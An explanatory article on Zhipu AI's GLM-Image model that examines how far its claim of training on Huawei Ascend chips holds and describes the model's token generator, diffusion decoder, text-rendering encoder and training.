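# GLM-Image: Zhipu AI's image model trained on Huawei Ascend chips

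## What is GLM-Image, and who made it?

GLM-Image is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Zhipu AI, a company in Beijing, released it on 14 January 2026. The model has 16 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns during training, with 9 billion in one part and 7 billion in the other. Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image on Huawei's Ascend chips and called it China's first state-of-the-art multimodal model to complete training on homegrown hardware, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). A multimodal model handles more than one kind of material, here text and images.

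Zhipu published the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. The weights are under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Customers can also pay to generate images through Zhipu's API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's computers. Each image costs 0.1 yuan, or about 1.5 US cents, according to TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026). Zhipu's English guide for developers, *GLM-Image*, lists the same price in dollars and recommends the model for posters, science diagrams, comic panels and social media covers, which all need legible text.

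The paid service accepts only text. The downloadable model can also edit an existing picture, change its style or put a person's likeness in a new scene, according to GLMImage's *GLM-Image*, a GitHub copy of Zhipu's notes for developers.

### Zhipu

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019 as a spin-out of the university. Alibaba and Tencent later invested in it, and OpenAI has named it as a rival.

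The company goes by several names. Its full Chinese name is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, shortened to Zhipu. It has used the brand Z.ai abroad since July 2025. It listed its shares in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, then changed that name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, according to the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) notice *Change of Company English Name* (2026).

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, six days before GLM-Image was released. The company had hoped to raise about $560 million and become the world's first listed "foundation model company", meaning one that makes large general-purpose models on which others build, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025). At the offer price of HK$116.20, it expected to receive HK$4.17 billion after costs and set aside 70 per cent of that for research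 on large models, according to prospectus figures on the financial site etnet.

Knowledge Atlas Technology needed the money. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports revenue of 724 million yuan and a loss of 4.7 billion yuan. Research and development alone cost more than four times its revenue.

Zhipu's main product is its family of GLM language models. GLM stands for General Language Model, a 2021 design in which a network learns by filling in passages removed from a text. GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. By November the company had reached GLM-5.4, which can also take in images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). GLM-5.2, from June 2026, has 743 billion parameters, about 46 times as many as GLM-Image.

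GLM-Image follows an earlier series of image models called CogView. Tang's group at Tsinghua published the first, an early Chinese text-to-image model, in 2021, and the series had reached CogView4 by March 2025. GLM-Image is instead named after Zhipu's language models, which fits because the larger of its two parts started as a copy of one of them, GLM-4-9B-0414.

On 16 January 2025, almost a year before GLM-Image's release, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations named on it. The department said in the rule (Federal Register, 2025) that these companies advance China's military modernisation by developing advanced AI. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, including American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that depend on them.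 Officials review each application with a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse the licence unless the applicant can show why they should grant it.

The most important item for an AI developer is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The US government had already barred Nvidia's best accelerators from all of China. The listing also covered the weaker models that Nvidia could still sell to other Chinese customers, and it applied to resale inside China as well as shipments from abroad.

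Zhipu replied that the effect on its business would be small, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Zhipu had an interest in saying so, but there is some reason to believe it. The rule restricts new supplies, not the accelerators Zhipu already owned. Zhipu also seems to rent much of its computing power, which a rule about supplying goods affects less directly. It reported capital expenditure of only 75 million yuan for 2025 and attributed the rise in its cost of sales mainly to fees for computing services. The developers' notes for GLM-Image even include speed measurements from an Nvidia H100, a chip that Washington barred from sale to China in 2022, though they don't record where the machine was located.

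### Huawei's part

Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group in Shenzhen, supplied the computing hardware and its low-level software. It calls its Ascend accelerators NPUs, or neural processing units. Nvidia's equivalents are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they were first used for video games.

Accelerators sit in a server, a computer built to run continuously in a data centre, alongside ordinary processors that run the program and assign work to the accelerators. In the server Zhipu named, the Atlas 800T A2, these processors are also Huawei's and are called Kunpeng, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip Stack* (2026). A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network and working on the same job.

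Engineers describe a neural network in a framework, a software library that turns the description into operations the chips can run. Most of the field uses PyTorch, which began at Meta and has had years of tuning on Nvidia chips. For GLM-Image, Zhipu used MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework.

The MindSpore project published its own announcement on the day of the release, *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026), whose title presents the model as joint work by Zhipu, Ascend and MindSpore. The text credits Zhipu with the design. Huawei's side claims to have supported the whole process, from preparing the data to the last stage of training, and to have added several new features to speed up training, though the passage on the Atlas servers mentions only the 9-billion-parameter half. So Huawei was closer to a development partner than to a chip seller. It also stood to gain, because a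 finished model from a well-known laboratory helps advertise its chips.

### Training, and why it asks more of the hardware

A neural network of this kind works on tokens, which are small, numbered units of data. A token in text is a word or a piece of one, and in the larger part of GLM-Image it can also represent a patch of a picture. During training, the network makes a prediction, and the software measures the error and calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce it slightly. The set of those corrections is the gradient. The software applies them and repeats the cycle a very large number of times.

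Pre-training, the long first stage of training, uses bulk data to give the model its general ability. Post-training then tunes the model's behaviour with selected examples, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better outputs. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Running the finished model, as happens whenever a customer requests an image, is called inference.

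GLM-Image can run on a single chip. The developers report that one H100 takes 64 seconds to generate a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, with memory use peaking at about 38 gigabytes. The model's 16 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 32 gigabytes of that.

Training needs much more memory. The system has to hold the parameters, the gradient, and running averages that steady the corrections. In a common recipe, these take about 16 bytes per parameter in total. The 9-billion-parameter half alone therefore needs 144 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results, while an H100 has 80. Engineers have to spread the job over several accelerators even if speed doesn't matter, and over many more to finish in weeks.

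When training is split across many chips, each group of chips usually processes its own share of the data, and all the groups must combine their gradients before any can begin the next step. One slow chip or congested cable therefore delays the rest. The MindSpore team describes two such delays. The CPUs issued instructions one at a time, which was too slow to keep the Ascend chips busy. Computation and communication also delayed each other when they shared a single queue.

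Hardware failures also do more harm in a long training run than in inference. If one accelerator breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of a thousand will lose one about every 44 hours, and a single failure can stop the whole job. Engineers save the state of the model at intervals and restart from the last good copy, but each restart takes time. Worse, a chip can return slightly wrong numbers without stopping the job, and the error spreads into the parameters. During inference, a failed request spoils one picture, and the user asks again.

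A chip can be good for inference without being practical for training. Huawei sells separate servers for the two jobs, the Atlas 800T A2 for training and the Atlas 800I A2 for inference. Zhipu had announced in August 2025 that its GLM models could run on Ascend chips. Training a model is a stronger test of the chips, so the claim that GLM-Image was trained on them drew more attention than the model's size alone would have.

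### Two families of image generator

Most image generators are either autoregressive or diffusion models. An autoregressive model, such as the first CogView, represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. This makes it good at following instructions, but a limited set of tokens loses fine detail, and an early mistake affects the tokens predicted after it. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture appears. It works on the whole image at once and is very good at texture and light, and by the early 2020s it had become the standard method. Legible text was still a common weakness. Small errors matter more in text than in most of a picture, because a misplaced stroke can turn a letter into a different one or make it unreadable. Many systems also receive the prompt as tokens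 of several letters each, which don't show the network how a word is spelled, and many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture in which thin strokes blur. Chinese is harder still because it has thousands of characters, some of which differ by a single line. Zhipu's guide calls this problem "forgetting characters while writing", a phrase Chinese speakers normally use for people who can read a character but no longer remember how to write it.

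GLM-Image has an autoregressive part that works out the picture's content and layout token by token, and a diffusion part that turns this plan into a detailed image, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"*. Zhipu also gave the diffusion part a separate component, the Glyph Encoder, to help it draw the strokes of written characters.

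## What exactly did Zhipu say was trained on Huawei chips?

Zhipu made the hardware claim twice in its Chinese announcement, with different scope. The headline claim covers all of GLM-Image, which Zhipu presented as the first state-of-the-art multimodal model trained entirely on domestic chips. In a more detailed sentence, Zhipu wrote that the model's "autoregressive structure" had gone through the full process, from data preparation to large-scale training, on Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore. Read literally, this covers only the autoregressive generator, the larger of the model's two parts, and not the diffusion decoder.

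The MindSpore team published much the same claim, with the broad and narrow versions in a single bullet point. In the label, the team calls GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art model trained "throughout" on an "independently innovated computing base", but the sentence that follows again covers only the autoregressive structure. With this description of the hardware, which is vaguer than Zhipu's "domestic chips", the team credits Chinese engineers with the system without saying where the parts came from.

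Zhipu's English technical post describes both halves of the model and how Zhipu trained them, but it doesn't mention the hardware. Zhipu doesn't seem to have published a technical report, which is where developers usually list their chips and training time. Researchers cite the post instead, for example in *FlashAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up autoregressive image generators. People who read only English therefore learned about the Huawei chips mainly from the press.

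### Did the decoder train on Ascend too?

The argument that the decoder was not trained on Huawei chips rests on the detailed sentence. Companies tend to draft specific statements more carefully than headlines, and Zhipu had good reason to mention the decoder if it could, since "both halves" would have been a stronger claim than "the autoregressive structure". A careful writer might have chosen this wording if the decoder had been trained on Nvidia chips.

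The MindSpore team's wording is too careless to rely on heavily, though. In the same bulleted list, the team mistakenly calls the decoder a "diffusion encoder". Its opening paragraph describes all of GLM-Image as a "discrete autoregressive image generation model", so "the model's autoregressive structure" could be a loose name for the entire design. The team also ends the detailed sentence by concluding that a state-of-the-art model can be trained on a fully home-grown system, which would be odd if 7 of the 16 billion parameters had been trained on something else.

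A technical detail also hints that Zhipu may have trained the decoder on Ascend. The MindSpore team lists a routine called AdamW EMA among Huawei's software for the chips. AdamW is a common method for updating a network's parameters, and EMA is a running average that smooths out their fluctuations. The team says the combination reduces swings in the error late in a diffusion model's training. The decoder is the only diffusion model in GLM-Image, so the routine would have had little relevance if Zhipu had trained only the generator on Ascend. But the team wrote that Huawei's software library "provides" the routine, not that Zhipu used it. The passage could be a product description in an article about GLM-Image.

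The MindSpore team also wrote that it had improved performance from data processing and pre-training through to fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish the wider claim, because it lists stages of training, not parts of the model. The generator also went through pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the list would be accurate even if the decoder had never run on an Ascend chip.

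Zhipu's remarks to reporters also leave it unclear whether the whole model was trained on Huawei chips. According to tech360.tv's *Zhipu AI Advances China's Chip Independence With Huawei-Trained Model*, which retells a South China Morning Post story, the company said the entire training process used the Atlas server, "from data preparation to the final run". This closely resembles the detailed sentence in the announcement, but refers to the whole model instead of the autoregressive structure, and may only be a paraphrase. In the only direct quotation from a Zhipu spokesperson, the spokesperson hopes the work will help others "explore the potential of domestic computing power".

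Zhipu could also have trained the decoder on Ascend chips with PyTorch, which runs on them too. That would make the headline true and explain why the sentence about MindSpore leaves out the decoder. Or Zhipu could have pre-trained the decoder on Nvidia chips and switched to Ascend for the later stages.

Zhipu probably did at least some of the decoder's training on Ascend, judging by the headline and the diffusion routine. But this is an inference from promotional texts, and neither Zhipu's announcement nor the MindSpore team's includes a plain statement about the decoder. There is a plain statement about the generator, though it rests on the word of the two companies that benefit from it.

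### What "entire training" leaves out

Even if Zhipu trained both halves on Ascend, it built the generator from an existing language model, GLM-4-9B-0414, and extended that model's vocabulary to include image tokens, according to the Chinese model card, *GLM-Image*. More than half of GLM-Image's parameters had therefore already been through a complete language training before they were trained on images. Unless that earlier training also ran on Ascend, "entire training" can only mean the training that came afterwards.

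No available statement from Zhipu names the chips used to train GLM-4-9B-0414. Nvidia chips are the likelier guess, though the evidence is circumstantial. tech360.tv reported that Nvidia chips dominated the development of leading models in China, and cited a person familiar with the matter who said it was not yet clear how well Ascend would work for training Zhipu's flagship language models. Zhipu would also have had an obvious reason to mention it in January 2026 if it had already trained the language model on Ascend.

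The decoder may not have been trained from scratch either. *Refining Words in Pictures* describes it as based on CogView4, Zhipu's previous image model. That could mean Zhipu copied CogView4's trained parameters, or only that it reused the design and trained new ones. In the first case, part of the decoder's training would have happened on whatever chips Zhipu used for CogView4.

The image tokenizer, which converts pictures into numbered codes, has a partly documented history that leads to American hardware. In its English post, Zhipu names X-Omni, an image model from the Chinese company Tencent, as the source. *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer built on SigLIP 2, an image-analysis network from Google DeepMind. The researchers added a table of 16,384 codes, trained it on tasks that involve understanding pictures, and then froze both parts so that later training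 couldn't change them. They don't name the hardware they used. According to *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), the SigLIP 2 networks were trained on up to 2,048 of Google's TPU v5e accelerators.

If Zhipu took over this tokenizer, the codes that GLM-Image learned to predict came from a network trained on American chips. The settings for a compressed copy of the decoder on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, list a table of 16,384 codes, the same size as X-Omni's. This match is consistent with reuse but doesn't prove it, because a team that trained a new tokenizer to the X-Omni recipe might well have kept the size. Even then, the recipe starts with Google's network, so a new tokenizer would probably have been built from that network too.

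For the Glyph Encoder, Zhipu also used an existing model, Glyph-ByT5. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed it at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities, starting with the published parameters of ByT5, a Google language model that reads text in very small units instead of whole words. They then trained it on up to a million artificial pairs of text and pictures of that text. Google is very unlikely to have used Ascend chips to train ByT5.

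This borrowing is normal. X-Omni combines a language model from Alibaba with an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs. Few developers would retrain a good component that they can download for free, and Zhipu's reuse of foreign parts doesn't mean that Chinese engineers couldn't have trained equivalents on Ascend. Zhipu can reasonably say that it used Huawei chips to teach GLM-Image to make pictures, at least for the generator. But this evidence doesn't show that Zhipu built the model without relying on any training done on foreign chips, and SigLIP 2 makes that unlikely.

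### How the claim grew in the press

Some reports stayed close to what Zhipu had said. *Z.ai releases GLM-Image, an open-source multimodal AI model trained on Huawei chips*, a Bloomberg story by Ding, attributed the claim to the company, and so did Invezz. Neither mentioned the narrower sentence about the autoregressive structure. TMTPost used that sentence's details but applied them to the whole model, so the full process from data preparation to training seemed to cover the decoder too.

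Other writers dropped the qualifiers from Zhipu's claim, which was to a first among state-of-the-art multimodal models. The Decoder called GLM-Image the first open image model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and eWeek called it "China's first fully domestically-trained AI model". eWeek's description is broader than Zhipu's claim because it covers every kind of AI, including language models. It also conflicts with the report from tech360.tv, which mentions a few earlier Chinese models trained on domestic chips, from companies such as iFlytek.

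Some coverage also described the hardware differently. The Decoder wrote that Zhipu had "likely" used Atlas 800T A2 chips, but the Atlas 800T A2 is a server, and its use had been stated as fact. Mammoth Times' *The Silicon Great Wall Cracks* (2026) named the Ascend 910C, a version of Huawei's accelerator. The MindSpore team names only the server, and Huawei's A2 servers normally carry the older 910B. The Mammoth Times article also described GLM-Image as "trained from scratch", which Zhipu's model card contradicts.

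A developer's blog post on the Chinese site Juejin, also titled *GLM-Image*, specifies a cluster of 64 accelerators and MindSpore 2.0. The post gives no source for either detail, and neither appears in the companies' announcements. Within weeks, a similar claim appeared about GLM-5, Zhipu's next large language model. Hugging Face's article *GLM-5* cites Reuters as saying that the model was trained entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, and adds that Zhipu hadn't confirmed it.

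### What Zhipu didn't disclose

Zhipu didn't publish the number of chips, the length of the training or the amount of data. *Refining Words in Pictures* points out that without the number of chips and the amount of processing, it is difficult to compare Huawei's efficiency with Nvidia's. Several other facts are missing:

- the version of the Ascend chip inside the servers
- how often hardware failed, and how much work Zhipu lost when it did
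- the cost of the training
- whether Zhipu used other chips for early experiments, or for the separate models that scored GLM-Image's pictures during reinforcement learning

The MindSpore team does report some gains in speed, but as percentages, without the speeds before and after.

A rough calculation suggests that Zhipu could have used either 64 Ascend chips, an unsourced figure, or 1,000. Geng and colleagues pre-trained Tencent's X-Omni, which has a similar design, on about 713 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 9-billion-parameter generator would need about 3.9 × 10²² operations for the same number of tokens. If each Ascend chip performed 100 trillion useful operations a second, 64 chips would finish in about ten weeks and 1,000 in less than five days. Zhipu may have used far more data than Tencent did, or less. Keeping 1,000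 chips working together is a much harder test of Huawei's system than keeping 64 working, but Zhipu's announcement doesn't give enough information to tell which size of cluster it used.

Zhipu could answer the question about the decoder in one sentence, but it would be more useful to publish a table of every training stage for each half of the model, listing the chips, their number, the hours and the framework. An auditor would need the cluster's job logs to check the table, since they record which machines ran each stage and when they stopped. Bills for any rented computing power would also help. The published weights can't settle the matter because they don't show which chips produced them.

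An engineer with the files for both models could, however, compare the weights of GLM-Image's tokenizer with those of X-Omni's. If they match, Zhipu reused X-Omni's tokenizer.

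## How does GLM-Image turn a prompt into a picture?

Suppose a user asks for a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel poster for a tea festival. The prompt describes a green teapot on a pale background and gives three lines of text in quotation marks: “春茶节” (Spring Tea Festival), “四月五日” (5 April) and “免费品尝” (free tasting). The generator must lay out the poster in image tokens before the decoder can draw it.

The developers strongly recommend first expanding the prompt with GLM-4.7, one of Zhipu's language models. The sample prompt in their notes, *GLM-Image*, is a long paragraph about a cake recipe that gives the position of every title, photograph and list of ingredients. When a user enters a short request, GLM-4.7 may therefore make some of the design decisions.

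### Writing the plan

The software first adds the picture's size, measured in tokens, to the prompt. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels of the finished picture, so the poster, a 1,024-pixel square, needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. A 2,048-pixel square needs 64 × 64 = 4,096, and an upright poster of 768 by 1,152 pixels needs 24 × 36 = 864. The software rejects any size whose sides aren't both multiples of 32 pixels.

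Before producing these tokens, the generator produces about 256 others that describe a small preview of the picture. For a square poster, the preview is a 16 by 16 grid, so each of its tokens covers as much of the design as four tokens in the full grid.

The reason for the preview lies in the order of the work. An autoregressive model fills in a grid from left to right and from top to bottom, choosing each token according to a probability that *SSD* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, writes as

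p(tᵢ | c, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the prompt and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the tokens so far. Because the preview comes first, the earlier tokens already include a rough version of the whole composition when the generator starts on the full grid. Otherwise, it would have to fix the top of the poster, including the size of the title, before producing anything for the bottom. In its English technical post, Zhipu traces the idea to relay diffusion, the method behind its earlier model *CogView3* (2024), which made a small picture and then enlarged it in a further stage.

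The code for running the model, which Zhipu published with Hugging Face, removes the preview tokens and passes only the full grid to the decoder. The preview therefore affects the poster only by influencing the tokens that follow it.

By default, the generator draws each token at random from the most likely candidates, which together make up 75 per cent of the probability. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce quite different layouts.

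For this poster, the 9-billion-parameter generator runs about 1,280 times, once for each token in the preview and the full grid, while the decoder takes only 50 steps by default. This helps explain why the generator took up most of the time in an early test on one Ascend chip. LMSYS's *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* (2026) reports that, before engineers improved the software, a picture took 155 seconds to make, 123 of them in the generator.

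### What an image token records

To train the generator, Zhipu needed a way to convert real pictures into tokens. A tokenizer does this by dividing a picture into patches and describing each patch with a vector, a list of numbers. It then finds the most similar vector in a fixed table, the codebook, and uses that vector's position in the table as the patch's token.

GLM-Image's codebook has 16,384 entries, or 2¹⁴, so each token holds 14 bits. The full grid for the poster takes up 1,792 bytes, compared with about 3 million for the finished picture uncompressed. Tokens this small have to leave out nearly everything about a picture, and developers of image models have made different choices about what to keep.

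One choice is to keep as much pixel detail as possible. To build a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), developers train an encoder, a codebook and a decoder together to reproduce the original picture. The resulting codes record colours, edges and texture well. But they are hard to predict, because differences no viewer would notice, such as in the grain of the paper behind the teapot, can change them.

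At the other extreme, a single vector can represent the whole picture, as in OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The vector captures the subject and style but records position poorly. It might encode that the picture is a poster for a tea festival, but not which of the three lines goes at the top.

Zhipu chose semantic-VQ tokens, which preserve the layout by keeping one code for each patch, though each code records mainly what its patch shows. The design comes from Tencent's X-Omni, whose tokenizer pairs Google's SigLIP 2 network with a table of codes. Geng and colleagues trained the codes by passing them through a small adapter to Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to complete tasks that required understanding the picture. Training adjusted the codes to reduce mistakes in those tasks, rather than errors in reproducing pixels. This usually favors codes that separate teapots from cups over codes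 that record the exact shade of green.

Each code in X-Omni's table is a vector of 2,048 numbers. Hugging Face's *GlmImage* documentation for the generator lists the same length for GLM-Image, a further hint that Zhipu reused Tencent's tokenizer.

The documentation also says the tokenizer's patches are 16 pixels wide, half the width each token covers in the output. The tokens for a 1,024-pixel poster therefore describe a 512-pixel version of it, and the decoder has to double the width and height and fill in the missing detail.

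These tokens are weakest at representing small writing. A Chinese character 32 pixels high takes up about one token. Several thousand characters are in common use, and the 16,384 codes also have to cover faces, leaves and everything else a picture might contain. One token can probably indicate that a patch contains small, dark Chinese text, but it can't reliably identify the character. Larger characters spread over more tokens, which can record more of their shape.

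### From tokens to pixels

Many different patches of pixels share the same semantic code, so a simple decoder trained to give one fixed patch for each code tends to produce a blurred average. *Kelix Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason Kelix, another model with semantic tokens, uses a diffusion model. A diffusion model can produce one sharp version out of the many that fit.

GLM-Image's decoder is a diffusion transformer with 30 layers, similar in design to the one in CogView4. It works on a latent, a compressed form of the picture. A separate network, the VAE (variational autoencoder), converts pictures into latents and back. For the poster, the latent is a grid of 128 by 128 points with 16 numbers at each, a twelfth as many numbers as in the picture itself. The decoder groups these points into two-by-two patches, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. The software copies each of the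 generator's 1,024 tokens into a two-by-two square so that the tokens line up with the patches.

Zhipu trained the decoder by flow matching. In the standard version of this method, the software takes the latent x₀ of a real picture, random noise ε of the same size and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the result is the clean latent, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the time and the conditions c, which here are the image tokens and the spelling of the text. It has to predict the velocity, ε − x₀, which points from the picture towards the noise. Training reduces the average squared error,

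‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

where v is the network's prediction.

The software draws the poster by starting with pure noise and moving against the predicted velocity in small steps. Suppose one number in the latent should end up as 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Moving back by 0.5 gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, the right answer in one step. In practice, the network can't predict the velocity exactly. Early on, the noise and tokens fit many possible posters, so the prediction is close to an average over all of them. The decoder gradually settles on one by repeatedly taking a small step and predicting again.

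The 50 steps aren't evenly spaced. The formula for their spacing appears in the notes to an independent version of the model for Apple computers, also titled *GLM-Image*. By that formula, a 1,024-pixel picture is still 76 per cent noise after half the steps, and a 2,048-pixel picture is 86 per cent noise. Large shapes cover more pixels in a bigger picture and remain recognisable under heavier noise, so the decoder needs to take more of its steps at high noise levels to get the composition right.

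Zhipu's post describes joining the tokens to the latent "along the channel dimension". Each token's information is attached to the patch in the same position, so the number of patches stays at 4,096. Adding the tokens to the end of the sequence instead would have made it 8,192 items long. In a transformer, every item exchanges information with every other, a process called attention, so doubling the length would have quadrupled the number of pairs.

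The code in vLLM, an open-source program for running models, converts the token and the latent patch into vectors of equal length and adds them together. This is equivalent to joining the two and passing the result through a linear layer, because multiplying a joined vector [a, b] by a matrix made of two parts, A and B, gives Aa + Bb, the sum of the separate products.

The decoder doesn't receive the prompt. Zhipu reasoned that the tokens already contain its meaning and that leaving it out avoids the need for a large text encoder. Alibaba's rival model, Qwen-Image, does need one. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), it uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to process the prompt for a diffusion model with 20 billion. This comparison slightly overstates GLM-Image's advantage, since its own 9-billion-parameter generator also has to process the prompt. Leaving out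 the prompt also means the decoder can't use it to correct errors, such as when the generator produces tokens for a cup instead of the teapot the user wanted.

To make the picture follow the tokens more closely, the software runs the decoder twice at each step, once with the tokens and text and once without. It then adds 1.5 times the difference between the two predictions to the second one. Many diffusion models use this technique, called guidance, and some let users replace the empty second input with a list of things to avoid. That option has no effect in GLM-Image, according to the notes to the Apple version. After the last step, the VAE converts the latent into pixels.

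### Spelling the text

The decoder receives only the quoted words from the prompt. The software finds any text inside straight or curly quotation marks or Chinese corner brackets and sends it to the Glyph Encoder. If a user leaves out the marks, the generator still receives the words, but the decoder gets no information about their spelling. vLLM's user guide, *GLM-Image*, therefore recommends putting quotation marks around any text that should appear in the picture.

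The search treats a straight apostrophe as a quotation mark, so if a prompt mentions "a chef's table and a baker's oven", the encoder would receive "s table and a baker" as text for the picture. Those words might not appear in the picture, since the generator wouldn't necessarily have left space for them.

The Glyph Encoder works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A common Chinese character takes three bytes, so the eleven characters on the poster become 33 bytes. Every character has its own sequence of bytes, even if it looks almost the same as another. For example, 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ visually only in which of their two horizontal strokes is longer, but their last bytes are different.

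The bytes contain no information about what a character looks like. Liu and colleagues taught their encoder to link bytes to the appearance of characters by comparing its output with that of DINOv2, an image-analysis network from Meta, which they kept fixed. Training moved the vector for a piece of text closer to the vector for a picture of that text, and further from the vectors for pictures of other texts. They also included near misses, such as "Hdppy" for "Happy", so that the encoder couldn't succeed by recognising the general appearance of a word.

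Liu and colleagues measured how much each property helped by adding different encoders to SDXL, an open image model. On prompts with at least 100 characters of text to draw, SDXL's original encoders got 19 per cent of the words right. Adding ordinary ByT5, which works on bytes but has not been trained on the shapes of letters, raised this to 42 per cent. The version trained on pictures reached 83 per cent, and 89 per cent when its training set was doubled to a million pairs. Exact spelling therefore helped a good deal, but connecting it to the shapes of letters helped more. These percentages are for SDXL and don't carry over to GLM-Image.

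GLM-Image puts the text vectors in the same sequence as the image patches. Its decoder is "single-stream", meaning that text and image pass through the same layers, and any patch can use information from any character. Qwen-Image keeps separate parameters for text and image.

GLM-Image's software sends the three lines of text to the decoder without their positions or anything to indicate that “春茶节” is the title. In the version of SDXL that Liu and colleagues built, each passage came with a box, and the model used the passage only inside that box. GLM-Image's decoder has to match the lines to the areas of writing in the token grid. The tokens may preserve enough of the shape of large characters to make this easy. Matching would be harder with several blocks of small text, because the tokens preserve less of their shape.

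### Editing a picture

Suppose the festival moves to 6 April. The user can submit the finished poster with an instruction to change the date, putting the new text in quotation marks. The software converts the old poster into tokens and gives them to the generator with the instruction. This time the generator writes the full grid without first making a preview, presumably because the old poster already provides a layout.

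If the decoder had only the new tokens, it would draw a similar but not identical poster. The curve of the teapot's handle or the texture of the background might change, since semantic tokens don't record such details. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), another model that combines an autoregressive part with a diffusion part, had the same problem and added the VAE's latent of the original picture. GLM-Image's decoder likewise receives the old poster as both tokens and a latent. The software adds no noise to this latent, as in the editing system *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026).

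Zhipu's method differs from that of Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing version of Qwen-Image, in how the old and new pictures interact. Qwen-Image-Edit puts both pictures in one sequence and uses full attention, so patches of each draw on patches of the other. Because the new picture changes at every step, the model has to process the old one again each time.

GLM-Image uses block-causal attention, in which patches of the new picture draw on the old picture, but patches of the old picture draw only on each other. The decoder can therefore process the old picture once, before the first step. The software caches the results from each layer and reuses them at all 50 steps. It ignores the cache in the second of the two runs at each step, so guidance strengthens the new picture's resemblance to the old one as well as the influence of the tokens.

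For two pictures of 4,096 patches each, full attention involves 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, pairs of patches in every layer at every step. Block-causal attention involves about 34 million, plus 17 million once at the start. The reduction grows when the user supplies more pictures, for example to put people from different photographs into one scene. With three reference pictures of the same size, each step needs a quarter as many pairs as full attention.

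The disadvantage is that the decoder has to process the old poster without any information about the edit. With full attention, the model can pick out different features of the original as the new picture takes shape. GLM-Image instead has to store a description that works for any change, whether a new date or a new background. Zhipu says in its post that the method still preserves detail competitively.

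## How were its two halves trained?

Zhipu trained the generator and the decoder separately. The generator learned to predict the tokens of real pictures from their descriptions, while the decoder learned to rebuild real pictures from their tokens by flow matching. Zhipu then tuned both halves by reinforcement learning, using different rewards for each. Its English technical post describes the generator's pre-training in some detail and the decoder's much more briefly.

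### From language model to image generator

GLM-4-9B-0414 could already interpret a prompt, but its vocabulary had no image tokens, so Zhipu added two layers to handle them. The vision embedding is a table that maps each image token to a vector the network can process. The vision output layer converts the network's result into a probability for each possible next image token. Hugging Face's documentation lists 16,512 entries in the image vocabulary, enough for the 16,384 codes and for markers such as the start and end of a picture. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, each layer has about 68 million parameters, so together they make up only 1.5 per cent of the generator.

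Zhipu froze the word embeddings, the table of vectors for words and parts of words, and trained the rest of the network. It didn't explain why, but freezing them likely helped the model keep what it had learned about how rare words relate to common ones. Captions use only a small part of a language model's vocabulary, so training the embeddings could have moved the vectors for common caption words and left the others in place.

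Geng and colleagues trained X-Omni more cautiously. They first trained only the new image layers, on 42 billion tokens, so that untrained parts wouldn't disrupt the language model. They then trained the whole generator on 629 billion tokens and finished with another 42 billion tokens of their best data.

During pre-training, Zhipu mixed the task of making a picture from text with that of making a new picture from an existing one and an instruction. In both tasks, the generator had to predict the tokens of the finished picture, so one network could learn both. Fine-tuning on selected examples followed, but neither Zhipu nor Huawei has described it.

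### Are semantic tokens easier to learn?

Zhipu supported its choice of semantic tokens with a comparison of training losses. The loss measures how badly the generator predicts the next token, averaged over the N tokens of a picture:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | c, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Zhipu reported a loss of about 7 with VQ-VAE tokens, which record pixel detail, and about 3 with semantic tokens. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7 is equivalent to choosing among about 1,100. Guessing at random among 16,384 codes would give a loss of 9.7.

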